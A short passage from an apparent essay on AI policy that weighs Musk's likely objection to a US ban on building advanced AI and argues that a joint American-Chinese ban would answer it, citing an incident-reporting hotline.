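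If the full ban became law, no American company could lawfully build the AI that Musk predicts. He would probably object that it could not bind China, as he did when Minton Beddoes asked about banning Chinese models in the United States. That is a strong objection to a ban in one country, but not to a joint American and Chinese ban. Musk says that both governments have the power to restrict dangerous models, and the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
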